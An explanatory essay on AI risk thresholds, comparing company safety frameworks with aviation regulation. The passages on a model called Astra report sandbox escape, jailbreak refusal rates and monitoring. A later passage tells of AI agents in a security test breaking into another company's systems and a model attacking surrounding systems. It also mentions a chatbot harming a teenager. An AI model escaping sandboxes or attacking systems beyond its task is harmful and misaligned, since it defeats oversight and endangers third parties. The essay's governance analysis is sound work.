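Few AI rules contain anything like aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Most describe abilities that a model is not allowed to have unless its developer adds safeguards. Companies usually write these descriptions themselves and judge their own models against them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that in aviation, the FAA sets the limit and companies have to meet it.

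Some AI laws set numerical thresholds, but for computing power rather than risk. The European Union's AI Act puts stricter duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶. Companies can measure training compute easily and forecast it early, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination.

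### Limits on harm and limits on ability

A risk threshold limits harm directly. For example, it might forbid a company from adding more than a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a cyberattack that costs $1 billion. Under a capability threshold, a company has to add safeguards once its model has a certain ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The public cares about the harm, but companies can test for the ability much more reliably.

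Koessler and colleagues see advantages in risk thresholds. If a company measures the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can hold both to the same standard, whereas separate capability thresholds might allow far more risk from one than the other. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is low enough. And because the limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, companies can adopt better ones as they appear.

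The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to ask separate assessors about each stage of an attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon, so that no single assessor controls the total. Somebody would also have to decide how much a life is worth and which of a general-purpose model's effects its developer should answer for. Koessler and colleagues rightly reply that companies already make such judgements, without stating them, whenever they release a model.

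They advise setting a risk threshold first, using it to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Suppose a government allowed AI to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a large biological attack. If ten people a year seriously attempted one, a model could raise each person's chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000. Experts would then estimate how much laboratory skill a model would need to raise the chance by that much, and companies would test their models for that level of skill.

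If 100 people attempted an attack, the model could give each only a tenth as much help, and a guess about the number of attackers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company that crossed one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

Borrowing a number from aviation wouldn't avoid these problems. Maritime regulators, for example, calculated aviation's revenue per death, using revenue as a measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Under such a rule, an industry that earns twice as much is allowed twice as many deaths. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would suit AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. A company could also loosen its safety limit by raising its prices.

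### From Seoul to the company frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate precautions. They could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, or in other ways, so a company could keep its promise without estimating probabilities. According to Raman and colleagues, 27 countries and the European Union also announced that they would define thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025. In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West wrote that governments and international bodies had still not agreed on how much risk from AI is acceptable.

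The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, companies must apply criteria for accepting risk and add a safety margin, in case their tests miss something, the model improves later or the safeguards fail. They must also explain in writing why they released a model and, in some circumstances, bring in independent assessors. But the code lets them express a risk as a word such as "moderate" instead of a percentage. This makes it hard to define a safety margin as clearly as an engineer can when designing a bridge to hold twice the expected load.

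The code may lack a number partly because the companies' own policies came first. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for AI rules in California, New York and the European Union. The current versions at three leading companies work in similar ways:

| Company | Example of an ability that calls for safeguards | What the company then looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helping someone with basic technical training to make a chemical or biological weapon | A "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
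| OpenAI | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google | Reaching a "critical capability level", for example in cyberattacks | Safeguards that bring the remaining risk to "an acceptable level" |

None of these tests includes a maximum probability of harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. OpenAI estimates probabilities for several kinds of risk, but uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

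Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains numbers too, but they describe abilities, such as a threshold that is met if AI is likely to be doubling the rate of AI progress. Anthropic says its new Risk Reports quantify the risk from its deployed models, and it uses them to explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. But it sets no limit beforehand, so readers can't tell what estimate would have led it to stop.

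Even capability thresholds require a lot of judgement. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for AI research required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise acknowledges "some level of subjective analysis".

### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's release of its model GPT-6 Astra shows how a capability threshold works in practice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also do this while the model is still in development. The decision on Astra went through these steps:

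1. **The threshold.** A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.
2. **The warning.** On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.
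3. **The tests.** Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. The model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra discovered two unknown ones while taking it. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.
4. **The finding.** On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded that the model was Critical.
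5. **The safeguards.** Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for an earlier model. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity.
6. **The decision.** OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It then released Astra, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* records, after planning to limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

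OpenAI's published account of these steps doesn't include a probability of harm. Readers can't calculate one from the refusal rate alone, because the harm also depends on how many attackers try, how often they try, and what the other safeguards catch. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting past them at least once. Monitoring might still stop that person, but OpenAI gives no figure for how often it would.

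The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and to tighten security before it was sure that the model was Critical. Acting before it was sure gave the company a safety margin in judging how capable the model was. A margin is much harder to find in the decision to release Astra, because OpenAI never said what refusal rate would have been too low. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, knows before testing that one failure in a million hours is too many for a catastrophic failure condition.

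### Riskier than what?

Companies often judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline. This makes sense for a single decision. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model protects few people and denies everyone else its benefits. Koessler and colleagues also favour measuring the added risk when AI worsens an existing danger, as long as companies state it in absolute terms. The same percentage rise means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

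But the result depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies variously compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models. If the baseline keeps moving, the total risk can grow without any company noticing, which they call a "boiling frog" dynamic. Suppose the chance of a disastrous cyberattack is 1% a year, and a company may release any model that adds no more than half a percentage point. The first release raises the risk to 1.5%, the next company takes that as its baseline, and after ten such releases the risk is 6%, even though every model met the limit.

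A careless competitor can make a dangerous model look safer. If one company's poorly protected model has already raised the risk from 1% to 3%, a second model that is just as capable and just as poorly protected might add only 0.1 percentage points, because attackers already have what they need. The second model would pass a test that counts only added risk, although it would have added two points if it had come first. Fixing the first model would then do little good, since attackers could switch to the second.

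When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google says "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". That may well be true, but every company can make the same argument about its competitors. Google also considers how well its own safeguards work and how often similar harms have happened, so a competitor's weak safeguards don't automatically justify a release.

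European transport regulators use a similar comparison with better results. They require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones, which works because those systems are already safe and each improvement raises the standard for the next. AI companies could keep their baseline from getting worse by tying it to a fixed date. OpenAI does this for one of its biological and chemical thresholds, which it measures against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A fixed date keeps a company from raising its threshold each time a competitor releases a stronger model. To limit the total risk, though, someone would also have to add up the risk from all the companies' models.

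### Borrowing the language of safety engineering

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", by which they mean using the vocabulary of safety engineering while dropping the standards behind it. Their main example is the safety case, which is traditionally an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, by a standard that somebody else has already set. They criticise an earlier Google framework for using safety cases to set the standard itself, which lets the company that builds the system choose it. They have a similar objection to how AI companies use the term "red-teaming". In security, it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond, while AI companies use it to mean prompting a model to see whether it produces harmful output.

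They contrast this with the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective systems. At the lowest level, a system may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it has to act, and at the highest, at most 1 time in 10,000. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of test requests, which would put its refusals at the lowest level. The comparison is harsh, because those requests were deliberate attacks and Astra has other safeguards. But with a similar standard for AI, an engineer could say which level the whole set of safeguards had to reach, and then test whether it did.

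Part of the developers' best answer is that a numerical limit would give a false impression of precision, because nobody can yet estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to show that a model meets it. Aviation guidance leaves software errors out of its probability calculations for much the same reason. The other part is that one company can't control the total risk. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what others did, and to pausing if it couldn't. It dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It can still choose to pause. It now publishes recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone, and separate plans that it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do.

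The first part is a good reason not to let a number decide everything, but it doesn't explain why companies should choose the standard as well as do the testing. The second part explains why a company might carry on when the risk is too high, but the company could still say how much risk would be too high and admit when the industry has passed that point. Anthropic's separate list of recommendations partly does this, but "strong argument" is still a vague standard.

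Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they treat capability testing as mostly speculative. Astra has since found previously unknown flaws in real software and used them to take control of a computer, which is what its threshold describes. Their objection is stronger for military and other safety-critical uses, because a general test can't show that a model is safe for a particular job.

### Copying aviation's institutions

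Aviation's figure for acceptable risk is hard to apply to AI, but its methods for finding and fixing problems might be easier to copy. Each method depended on conditions that only partly exist in AI.

**Confidential incident reporting** works in aviation because pilots and controllers can admit mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names from reports. They are also usually protected from punishment for honest errors. AI has plenty of incidents to report but no neutral body like NASA to collect them. Ziosi and colleagues note that the existing public databases are voluntary and don't work well together. The European Union's AI Act and Californian law require companies to report certain serious incidents, but people in aviation learn most from mistakes that did no harm. Anthropic has a policy to protect employees who report possible breaches of its safety rules. Governments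 could build on this by letting employees of any AI company report near misses to an outside body. Confidential reporting is probably the easiest of aviation's institutions to copy, because it doesn't require anyone to agree on an acceptable level of risk.

**Shared data** is useful to airlines because they fly the same few types of aircraft and investigators record causes in standard codes, so airlines can learn from one another's problems. AI companies share some weaknesses too. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common scale for rating such attacks, which could become AI's equivalent of the standard codes. However, companies disclose little about how people use their models, partly to protect privacy and trade secrets. Publishing a weakness is also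 more dangerous in AI than in aviation, because an attacker can read the report and use the method before anyone has fixed the flaw. AI companies would therefore need a restricted channel for the most dangerous findings, with summaries for everyone else.

**Independent investigation** needs evidence, a legal right to see it, and investigators who don't answer to the manufacturer or the regulator. For AI, the evidence often exists. After a 16-year-old died by suicide in April 2025, his conversations with ChatGPT showed that it had given him harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times over several months. But companies hold most of these records, and outsiders often see only what the companies choose to share. In 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's security tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have prevented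 this. It may be right, but its evidence is its own retrospective testing, which an independent investigator could check. OpenAI turned the incident into a new test, in which an earlier model tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. An investigation board could make sure other companies learned the same lesson.

Outside assessors who test AI models today are often not fully independent of the developer. Ziosi and colleagues report that the developer may choose and pay the assessor, decide what the assessor examines, and block publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include paying assessors from a common fund, rotating them from a list that a regulator keeps, and giving them a legal right to publish. Even with those changes, few organisations would have the expertise and computing power to do the work.

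**Licensing** works in aviation because a design changes little for years, regulators know which failures to look for, and the FAA can refuse permission to fly. AI models change every few months, and a licence for a general-purpose model would have to cover uses nobody has thought of. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that aviation regulators certify a particular type of aircraft rather than vehicles in general. Licences for particular uses of AI, such as controlling a power grid, would be closer to aviation's approach, but they wouldn't address a model that is dangerous in the hands of anyone with access to it. Regulators would have to license the most capable models themselves to address that risk.

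An AI licence would also have to start earlier than a licence to sell. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. The FAA requires permission even for test flights, so an AI licence could start before the riskiest training and testing. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. They would still have to decide how much risk is too much, using the same uncertain estimates that companies have now, but they wouldn't earn anything from approving the model.
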